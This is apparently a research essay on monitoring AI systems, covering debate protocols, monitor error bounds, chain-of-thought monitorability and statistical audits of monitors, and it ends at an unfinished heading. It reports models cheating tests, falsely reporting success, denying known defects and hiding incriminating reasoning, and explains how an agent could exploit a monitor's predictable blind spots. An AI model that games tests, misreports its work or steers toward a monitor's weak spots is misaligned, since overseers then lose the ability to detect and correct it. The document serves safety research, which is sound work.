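When the monitored system chooses its own actions, an imperfect monitor's scores do not give an upper bound on the harm. If the system in the example decided to do harm half the time, and the monitor could not detect the change, the scores would still add up to 10 expected harms when the true number was 5,000.

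A low miss rate can help here because it does not depend on how often the system attempts harm. If a monitor misses 5% of deliberately harmful actions and the system cannot predict which, the chance that three independent attempts all pass is 0.0125%. But a single attempt still has a 5% chance of passing, which may be too high if the harm is irreversible. The miss rate must also be the same for every kind of harmful action that the system can recognise. When base rates differ, a monitor usually cannot have both this property and uninformative misses, because calibration conflicts with equal error rates.

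Many systems may have only partial knowledge, like a programmer who writes a huge program in haste and is sure it contains bugs but can't point to one. Research on debate between AI systems has studied this situation in the most detail.

### Obfuscated arguments

In one form of debate, an AI system defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. A second system challenges one of them, the first splits that subclaim further, and they repeat this until a claim is simple enough for a human to judge. The method relies on the challenger to find the false subclaim. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that in their experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

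Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater claims a large number x is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that x is not prime, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors, and RSA encryption relies on this. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both sides can run the test and know that at least one of these subclaims is false, but the challenger can identify a false one only by learning roughly where a factor lies. If the debater keeps dividing each range into ten, after ten rounds there are ten billion ranges, at most two of which contain a factor. A challenger who picks at random will almost certainly pick a true claim, and the dishonest debater will win.

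Barnes and Christiano compare this with an honest argument on the same question. The honest debater uses a chain of mathematical steps to show that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that one of the steps must be wrong, without knowing which. The judge therefore hears the same dispute in both cases, where one side insists that there is a flaw somewhere and the other says that each step is very probably right. Spot checks barely help, because steps in the dishonest argument pass almost as often as those in the honest one, which always pass.

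Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in a proof. But as far as they could tell, every physics question they studied allowed obfuscated arguments without a sign like this for the judge to recognize. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

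### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the challenger an easier job. It no longer has to find the false subclaim, only to say how probable each subclaim is. The "prover" corresponds to a monitored system, the "estimator" to its monitor and the estimator's probabilities to scores. The debate runs as follows:

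1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims that together settle it.
4. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the subclaims before it.
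5. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the claim counts as true. If the prover named a direction, it gains on average the difference between the new probability that the subclaims imply and the estimator's earlier one, or loses that amount if it named the wrong direction.
6. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.
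7. In the last round, the human judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and each round carries higher stakes than the one before.

To see why this helps, suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can do better than guess which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to one point. With q subclaims, the errors are 1/q and then 1/q², so the prover's reward is tiny. The estimator can still be certain that the main claim is false, because it can be sure that one subclaim is false without knowing which.

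The general proof uses a version of outcome indistinguishability in which the tests are small programs that can run the prover itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities no such test can tell from the truth, except with a small advantage δ. The prover's own choice of a subclaim and a direction is one of these tests. Let Y be 1 if the chosen subclaim is true, S the estimator's probability for it, and A the prover's direction (+1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right"). The prover's average gain from the choice is

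E[ A × (Y − S) ]

This is also the test's advantage, so it cannot exceed δ. Nothing the prover uses to choose helps it predict where the estimator is wrong, so the selection argument applies here, with a direction added.

This design addresses two of the failures described above. The tests can run the prover, so they cover whatever information it uses. The proof constructs the estimator only after fixing the prover's strategy, so a new estimator is required if the prover changes.

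### What the theorem promises and costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds for questions that are n bits long.

- **Soundness:** for every prover, some estimator holds the prover's average reward to at most (share of correct answers)/n + η, where η is a small tolerance.
- **Completeness:** an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, meaning one that small errors cannot overturn, earns an expected reward of at least (1 − ε)/n, however powerful the estimator. Here ε is the size of error that the argument must withstand.

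If ε is 5% and η is negligible, an honest prover earns at least 0.95/n, which is more than a prover that is right 80% of the time can earn on average (at most 0.8/n). If the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then plays its best response, the prover's best strategy answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly. This result requires nearly all questions to have honest, stable arguments.

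The rising stakes protect the honest prover. An estimator that lies about the main claim must eventually either answer truthfully or face the judge's verdict, and the honest prover gains more in that round than it could have lost in all earlier rounds combined. With ε at 10%, each round counts 80 times as much as the previous one.

The computation required is harder to accept. The estimator's size grows in proportion to 4^q because it must represent a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims give a factor of about a million. But the theorem requires q to be at least a multiple of 8/ε, and if ε is 10% and the multiple is 1, the factor is 4^80, or about 10^48. The equilibrium result also requires η to be of order ε/n, which makes the estimator's size grow roughly as n³. The protocol therefore saves work only when the full written-out argument is much larger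 than the estimator. The theorem establishes that for a fixed ε the computation grows moderately with the length of the question, but it doesn't show that this much computation is feasible.

The proof also gives no practical way to build the estimator. Its construction, like that of Dwork and colleagues, repeatedly corrects the estimator's probabilities, and each correction requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds a suitable estimator. The training signal is at least much stronger than with random checks. If the full argument has n^c steps, random checks need about n^c debates to catch one flaw, while prover-estimator debate gives a useful signal after about n debates.

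### Objections and replies

In the theorem, an argument is stable if changing each subclaim's probability by less than ε changes the claim's probability by less than ε/2. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps is not stable. If the estimator rates each correct step at 99%, the conclusion gets a probability of only 0.99^100, or about 37%. Each estimate is within one percentage point of the truth, so the honest prover has no large error to point out, and the judge doubts a true claim. A dishonest prover gains nothing from this, because soundness does not require stability. For a monitor, the equivalent problem would be a false alarm rather than a miss.

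Beth Barnes raised this limitation in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Barnes praised the formal work but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment. Jacob Pfau asked why showing that the problem affects only honest provers was not progress. Barnes replied that this had always been the problem, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

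Barnes saw two ways forward. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because most of what debaters know can be supported by a short, stable argument. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have found such arguments if they had used more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect when the debaters would know which part of an argument was flawed.

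Brown-Cohen and colleagues also rely on independent evidence in their proposal for making arguments stable. They support each basic judgement with many pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. This works only if the pieces are independent, which the judge cannot establish by answering more questions. A developer who relies on voting needs independence for safety as well as usefulness, because pieces of evidence that share a flaw can make the majority wrong.

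*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, calculates how much correlated errors matter. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only 0.03% of the time, and adding more pieces lowers the rate further. If all the errors come from one shared assumption, the majority is wrong 1% of the time however many pieces there are. Checking pieces one at a time cannot distinguish the two cases. If the correlation between errors is even 1%, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of ten research papers that all seem to show an AI system is safe but share one unproven theory of how such systems behave. It concludes that existing debate protocols do not handle correlated evidence satisfactorily.

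The guarantee is also an average over questions. A prover that is right on 96% of them could be wrong on the most important 4%. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness with a protocol that works for each question separately. The prover still splits claims into subclaims and states which are true. The challenger can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, which wins the debate, or pick a subclaim at random to examine further.

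Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and the prover lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, the prover must have falsely listed at least a sixth of all the papers, so checking one listed paper at random finds a false listing at least a quarter of the time. If the prover instead lists 50 papers out of 99, one false listing is enough to change the result, and a random check finds it only one time in 50.

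Li and colleagues summarise this with a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Over d rounds, the challenger catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this minimum is about one in a thousand, so a few thousand repetitions would almost certainly expose the error. Checking every endpoint of the argument, with 99 papers at each level, would take more than nine billion judgements. The challenger picks at random where to look, so the guarantee does not depend on what the prover knows.

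This protocol handles the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate, so it does not answer Barnes. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgement only by asking the judge questions. To check fragile arguments efficiently, researchers would need to know something about how the judge's answers are related.

Another commenter asked what happens if the prover has information about a flaw that the estimator lacks. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same information, and that developers might achieve this by using similar models and giving the estimator access to the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expects arguments that the estimator cannot defend against. The theorem therefore does not cover the most common arrangement, in which a cheap monitor watches a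 more capable system.

Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as rating every negative-sounding claim improbable. Irving treats this as a separate problem, because such a bias could make even checking every step unsafe. He tries to deal with it by assuming that people err on at most a fraction ε of questions.

### Are AI errors patterned?

The selection argument would matter less if AI systems failed at random, because an agent would then have no weak group to prefer. Researchers disagree about whether these failures are random.

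*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, predicts that even AI systems with no hidden aims will make patterned errors. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Because copies of a model share weights and training data, they tend to make the same mistakes. According to the paper, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Such failures are frequent, but many are still easy to catch. The claim that errors will concentrate where reviewers are weakest rests mainly on an argument about incentives.

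Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reach a different conclusion. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average response is from the right one, and variance measures how much the responses differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error due to variance. If a model fails a single software test on a share p of its attempts, the error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is 1 − p. It is 0% for a model that always fails the test and 90% for one that fails it a tenth of the time.

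The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, coding and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This was true even across attempts at the same question, where longer reasoning barely changed accuracy. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent often cannot undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues predict that AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents and are less likely to involve consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

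*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that error-incoherence reveals little about danger. A model that is almost never wrong can have very high error-incoherence, while a broken model that always gives the same answer has an error-incoherence of zero. The critique also notes that in another model family, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. A reply on behalf of the research team agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

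Kinne (2026) adds in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that the method needs a known right answer. Without a benchmark, it cannot detect a model whose answers stay consistent while drifting away from the truth. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement limits what they can measure about open-ended goals. They also warn that bias could dominate if developers train a model on a badly specified objective. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which human approval is a flawed measure of good research. The Hägele and Bowkis papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the first studies tasks with clear answers and the second is about tasks without them.

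A more basic difference for a monitor is that error-incoherence compares repeated attempts at one task, while an agent exploits differences between tasks. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, 100 of which involve time zones. It fails 10% of its attempts at those 100 tasks and never fails the others. Its error-incoherence is 90%, yet anyone who sees that a task involves time zones knows that the risk of failure is 10% rather than the average 1%.

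The study's data contain such a pattern. Models were less accurate on questions that made them reason for longer, so an observer who knew how long a model usually spent on a question could partly predict its errors, even though the errors varied between attempts. This difference gives an agent no advantage if the monitor's scores already reflect it. Otherwise, an agent that takes on more of the long tasks will do more harm than its scores indicate.

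## Harm that the monitor's input cannot reveal

A monitor can miss a harmful action because nothing in its input distinguishes that action from a harmless one, or because it fails to use evidence that the input does contain. Developers can reduce the second kind of miss by improving the monitor, but they can reduce the first only by giving the monitor more information.

### A limit for every monitor with the same input

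Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful cases a monitor flags and the share of harmless cases it passes. A monitor that guesses scores 50%, however rare harm is. Let P₁ be the distribution of the monitor's inputs in harmful cases, P₀ their distribution in harmless cases, and F the set of inputs that the monitor flags. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ [P₁(F) + 1 − P₀(F)]

= ½ + ½ [P₁(F) − P₀(F)]

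≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

The last step holds because the total variation distance, TV, is the largest such difference over all events. A monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of fixed rules, so it cannot do better than the best of them. A monitor reaches the limit if it flags exactly the inputs that are more probable in harmful cases than in harmless ones.

The same inequality limits the two error rates directly:

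miss rate + false alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV

If the distance is 0.3 and the developer tolerates false alarms on 1% of harmless actions, the monitor must miss at least 69% of harmful ones. This bound applies even to a monitor with unlimited computing power, whereas the hardcore lemma concerns errors that monitors of limited size cannot avoid.

### Misses that someone else can predict

Suppose an assistant serves many customers and sometimes gives one customer another's delivery address. A monitor reads the conversation but cannot see customer records. If leaked addresses look just like correct ones, the distance is zero, and the monitor can do no better than giving every conversation the same score. Its misses are then uninformative to anyone who sees only the conversation, but a clerk with the customer records could identify every leak.

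A monitored agent is often in the clerk's position, so showing that a monitor has reached the limit does not show that the agent cannot predict the monitor's misses.

### A data-leak task with a known limit

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) turns the address example into an experiment with 40 scenarios. In each one, a user asks an assistant for a piece of personal data, and the assistant states a value. A language model monitor then decides whether to release the conversation or block it as a leak of another customer's data.

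Researchers usually cannot calculate the total variation distance, but Xu constructed the data to make it zero. Each type of data has a pool of four plausible values. A program draws two different values from the pool and randomly assigns one to the user and one to the other customer. Either value is equally likely to be the user's own, so the displayed value has the same distribution whether or not there is a leak.

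The program makes some leaks visible by taking the other customer's value from the wrong pool with probability λ. The assistant might then say that the user's delivery address is "O+", a blood type. The pools don't overlap, so the distance is exactly λ.

Xu tested nine models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When the distance was 0, they all scored about 50%, the best possible result. When the distance was 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right pool scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best model reached 70%. An average of 60.9% means the miss rate and false alarm rate add up to about 78%.

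Xu defines a monitor's oversight gap as the difference between the limit and the monitor's balanced accuracy. At a distance of 1, the gap ranged from 30 to 49 points across models and had no detectable relation to their general ability. Some models gave nearly the same verdict every time.

When Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the data requested, the average of the seven models in this test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of their gap. When the distance was 0, the same instruction made little difference (50.3% before and 49.2% after). The models could therefore recognise many of the visible leaks but did not check for them without the instruction.

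A sign can also be present but unrecognisable. In another version of the task, leaks showed one particular value from the correct pool, and clean conversations never did. The distance was again 1, but the models averaged 49.8% and the 20-line program scored 50%. To detect these leaks, a monitor would need information about which value Xu's program had chosen, and general knowledge about addresses would not help.

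### Imagined and executed second runs

A developer can get the missing information by running the request again with different data in the other customer's account. If the assistant's answer changes, it depended on that data. Xu compared this with asking the monitor to imagine the second run. Under the comparison rule, the monitor was to block the conversation if the two values differed and approve it otherwise.

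| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining a second run |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One conversation and the user's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

The six models in the last row had no trouble comparing two values when told to, but many did not do so unprompted. Imagining the second run did not help because the models mostly repeated the value they had just seen. Their imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Xu also let the models answer that they could not verify the conversation, which was the correct response when the distance was zero. They gave that answer only 12.6% of the time.

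Executed runs also have limits. A monitor that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. A monitor that flagged any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean conversations, because the assistant's wording varied at random. If another customer's data shifts the distribution of answers by a small distance ε, detecting the shift takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, or 10,000 runs for a shift of 1%. A system could also behave differently if it recognises a test run.

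The benefit also varied between tasks. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, in which an assistant agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses. Monitors given one conversation again performed at chance (49.6%). Giving them two runs and a rule raised the average to 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule than without it.

### A flaw that two model judges missed

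In an earlier version of the benchmark, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven about once in 36,000 sets of 28 tosses. The pattern was a clue to whether a value had been leaked, but two leading language models reviewed all 40 scenarios and wrongly agreed that nobody could detect a leak from the conversation alone.

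A monitor could therefore beat chance by flagging large values. The flaw invalidated three of Xu's findings. For example, models that had the user's true value but no rule scored 90% before the coin toss was added and 68.2% afterwards, so part of their earlier success had come from the size of the values. A developer who claims that an input contains no sign of harm should therefore prove it from how the cases were generated, as Xu later did, rather than rely on reviewers' failure to find one.

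Xu's proof applies to any monitor, but the measured gaps may not last. The study cost about $6, most of its conversations had only one exchange, and nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relation between ability and the gap. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are well behind the best models of late 2026, which might detect a blood type given as an address without an instruction to check for it. One added instruction changed the average by 25 points, so other wordings could change it too.

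Somewhat newer models have also failed to use the information they had. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1 to judge three other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect by majority vote. For one of the three models, their label matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. Across all three, the judges labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

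Human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' agreement with either expert was about 0.15. Telling the judges what to check was not enough to fix this. When Li and colleagues required them to quote evidence from the code, the judges labelled almost none of the analyses as correct. The researchers expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to judge better.

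### What a reasoning trace can add

Developers can give a monitor more information by letting it read the monitored model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a "new and fragile opportunity", and there are signs that it is weakening. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, though OpenAI had seen no evidence that it conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that this kind of monitoring will very probably stop meeting OpenAI's needs within a year.

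A trace can omit an important influence even when the model has no reason to hide it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid disease from patient records, with and without the sentence that gave the patient's sex. If a model is right 50% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers with the sentence depended on that sentence. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence.

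In these cases, the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning first, so it could not have settled on the diagnosis and then invented a justification. As in Xu's experiment, comparing runs revealed an influence that a single trace did not. But the comparison shows only how often the influence occurs, not which answers it affected. Bürger and colleagues studied harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

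### Information about the output and information about harm

Anwar and colleagues analysed in February 2026 when a trace can help a monitor. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the model's output and Y whether the output is harmful. The proof of their bound on the benefit, √(2 I(Y; Z | X)), where I is conditional mutual information, has three steps:

1. For a given prompt and trace, the best guess about harm improves by at most the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each outcome with and without the trace.
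2. Pinsker's inequality limits this sum to √(2D), where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the probabilities with the trace differ from those without it.
3. The average of D over all prompts and traces is I(Y; Z | X). An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, which gives the bound.

They also calculate how much information a monitor needs from the trace. If the chance of harm given the prompt is 50%, the monitor needs at least 0.12 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

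If harm depends only on the prompt and the output, the information that the trace gives about the output splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first term on the right is information about harm, and the second is everything else the trace reveals about the output. Neither can be negative, so a trace that reveals nothing about the output cannot help the monitor. But a trace can reveal a lot about the output and nothing about harm. Suppose a model tosses one fair coin to choose a program's file name and another to decide whether the program deletes the user's data. If the trace contains only the file name, it gives one bit of information about the output and none about the deletion.

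A real monitor can miss harm even when the trace contains the information needed to detect it. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between failing to work out what the model will output and failing to recognise that output as harmful. A monitor that is a copy of the monitored model avoids the first failure because it interprets the trace as the model does. The second is closer to Xu's finding that monitors did not check the relevant value even though it was in their input.

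### Does more mutual information improve monitoring?

Anwar and colleagues then rewarded models for traces that were informative about the models' outputs. For each prompt, they sampled 16 traces, each with its own output. The reward was higher when an output was more probable after its own trace than after the 16 traces on average. Computing this reward requires no labels for harm.

They tested the reward on models that cheated with outputs that passed a flawed grader but failed a stricter check. The table compares models trained with and without the reward. Its last column, calculated from the cheating rates, gives the accuracy of a monitor that always answers "no cheating".

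| Task | Mutual-information reward | Cheating rate | Monitor's accuracy | Always "no cheating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | no | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| Coding | yes | 12% | 89% | 88% |
| Mathematics | no | 97% | 6% | 3% |
| Mathematics | yes | 1% | 94% | 99% |
| Formal statements of theorems | no | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Formal statements of theorems | yes | 26% | 51% | 74% |

The monitor's accuracy rose sharply on all three tasks, but the last column suggests an explanation other than better traces. On the coding task, the monitor did about as well as one that never raises an alarm, both with and without the reward, so its accuracy could have risen simply because the models cheated less. Less cheating is valuable, but the higher accuracy doesn't show that the traces revealed the cheating that remained.

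In another experiment, the monitor had to predict from a small model's traces whether the model would solve simple equations. The run with by far the highest mutual information estimate produced traces the monitor could not decode, and the model solved far fewer equations. The estimate uses the monitored model's own probabilities, so it measures how much that model can infer from the trace, which may be much more than the monitor can.

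### Training for monitorability

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, later addressed both problems. They made mutual information the main goal of a separate training stage and concentrated on the least informative traces. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from giving its words new private meanings. On a coding task, they reported the monitor's false alarms separately from the share of cheats it caught.

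| Coding model | Cheating rate | Cheats caught | False alarms | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| After the full method | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |
| After training for longer traces only | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 26.5% |
| After the full method without the penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |

The full method reduced undetected cheating from about 85% of outputs to about 17%. Most of the reduction came from the model cheating less, which alone would have lowered the figure to about 26%. The researchers call this replacement, because the model changes what it does. They distinguish it from revelation, in which the model still cheats but the cheating is visible in its trace.

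By the total variation bound, the difference between the share of cheats caught and the false alarm rate can never exceed the total variation distance between the monitor's inputs in cheating and honest cases. Before the new training, this difference was slightly negative, so the monitor's decisions gave no evidence that its input contained any sign of cheating. Afterwards it was about 34 points, which is evidence that the remaining cheats had become easier to detect. Without the penalty the difference was also about 34 points, so the monitor in that case caught more cheats mainly by raising more alarms. The models trained only to write longer traces had a difference of about 1 point, so length does not explain the gain.

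In a customer-support test, a model denied a known product defect in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%. Developers often train models to reason more briefly, which can remove details that a monitor needs. On a set of science questions, the method recovered 56% of the resulting loss in monitorability, as rated by another language model, and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

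Anwar and colleagues also tested ordinary models on three safety benchmarks. A monitor read the question and part of the trace and predicted whether the final answer would be safe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The balanced accuracy of a probe, which makes the same prediction from the model's internal activations, rose from 71.4% to 80.2%.

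The model computes those activations from the same question and partial trace, so the probe has no information about the case beyond what is in the text. By the bound, the probe's results imply a distance between the texts that lead to safe and unsafe answers of at least 0.43 before training and 0.60 afterwards, apart from sampling error. The monitor's results imply lower bounds of only 0.28 and 0.49. The text therefore contained signs of harm that the monitor did not use, before and after training. Some of these signs may have been in the question rather than the trace, because the monitor and the probe also had access to the question.

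The researchers have not yet established how well these gains persist after further training or under deliberate attempts at evasion. Their method also rewards information about the output as a whole, so a model could earn the reward with a trace that describes everything about its output except the harmful part.

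## Testing whether anything predicts the missed harm

The direct way to test an uninformative-miss guarantee is to look for something that helps predict harm once the monitor's score is known. Researchers at MIT and Yale designed a simple test of this kind to find out whether doctors know things about their patients that an algorithm does not. The test needs only small changes to work on a monitor.

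### Swapping predictions between near-identical cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, start with cases for which they have the inputs available to an algorithm, an expert's prediction and the outcome. They test whether the prediction and the outcome are independent given the inputs. If they are, the expert adds nothing to the best algorithm that uses those inputs. The test works as follows:

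1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical or nearly so.
2. Calculate the expert's loss, such as the share of predictions that were wrong.
3. For each pair, toss a fair coin and, if it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions. Leave the outcomes alone.
4. Calculate the loss again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 1,000.
6. Take as the p-value the share of repetitions in which the loss was lower than in the original data, with ties broken at random.

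If the expert knows nothing useful beyond the inputs, chance determines which member of a pair received which prediction, so swapping the two predictions should lower the loss as often as it raises it. If swapping nearly always raises the loss, the expert was distinguishing cases that the algorithm can't tell apart.

Most pairs don't affect the result, because a swap changes the loss only if the two cases differ in both the expert's prediction and the outcome.

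### Emergency-room doctors

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Guidelines recommend using the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which is based on nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, to decide who can safely go home. The researchers treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, meaning that the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

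The physicians made the right decision for only 55% of patients. They admitted 86%, though only about 42% had a bad outcome. A rule that admitted only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who had bad outcomes, compared with about 1% for the physicians.

The test shows that the physicians knew something the score did not include. The table gives the number of pairs in which a swap would have changed the loss.

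| Pairs compared | Physicians right | Physicians wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

In the first four rows, the two patients in every pair had identical values for all nine facts. With 1,000 pairs, only 44 mattered, and in 42 of them the physicians had admitted the patient who turned out to need it. Tossing a coin for each pair would do that well less than once in ten billion attempts. One possible explanation is blood-thinning medication, which makes bleeding more dangerous but is not part of the score.

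A second monitor could likewise be less accurate than the first and still predict some of its misses.

### College advisers

The hospital study treats the expert as a forecaster whose prediction does not affect the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to experts who intervene. They studied advisers at Georgia State University who met regularly with students and recorded which of 20 kinds of advice they gave. The researchers paired students who had similar administrative records, such as school grades and family finances, and tested whether the advice predicted the students' later results.

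The data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found that five kinds of advice predicted either high grades that term or enrolment the next term. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 pieces of advice, so about two-thirds of it might have drawn on knowledge missing from the records.

Three of the five predicted worse grades. Advisers may have recognised students in trouble, or the advice may have done harm. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind cannot settle the matter. They construct two causal models that produce identical data, although only one involves expertise. They turned to the advisers' written notes for further evidence. Even a positive result can mislead, since students who ask for help with next term's schedule probably already plan to return.

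If the second monitor's verdicts can stop an action, they can prevent the harm the monitor predicted, and a good monitor would then look like a poor one. A developer can avoid this by running the second monitor silently, so that its verdicts do not block actions or alert anyone.

### The test applied to a monitor

Alur and colleagues note that their test can use an algorithm's prediction as its input. For a monitor, the score replaces the patient's nine facts, a second monitor's verdict replaces the physician's decision, and harm is the outcome. The developer takes the labelled cases that passed the first monitor, sorts them by score, pairs neighbours, and swaps the second monitor's verdicts within each pair.

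Cases are much easier to pair by score. Alur and colleagues warn that their method does not scale to inputs with many features, because few such inputs are close to one another. A score is a single number, so even a modest sample contains many close pairs.

Monitor A misses 5 harmful actions in a weak group of 50 and gives all 99,905 passed actions the same score. If a second monitor flags exactly the actions in the weak group, each of the 5 harmful actions will almost certainly be paired with a harmless action that the second monitor doesn't flag, so all five informative pairs will favour the second monitor. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

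Pairing wastes much of the evidence here. Because all the scores are equal, the developer could instead shuffle the second monitor's verdicts among all the passed actions. The chance that 50 randomly placed flags would include all 5 harmful actions is less than one in a quadrillion. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that, under suitable smoothness conditions, pairing loses at most a constant amount of statistical power compared with the best possible test. But with only a few harmful cases, even that loss can determine the result.

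### Why every such test needs an assumption

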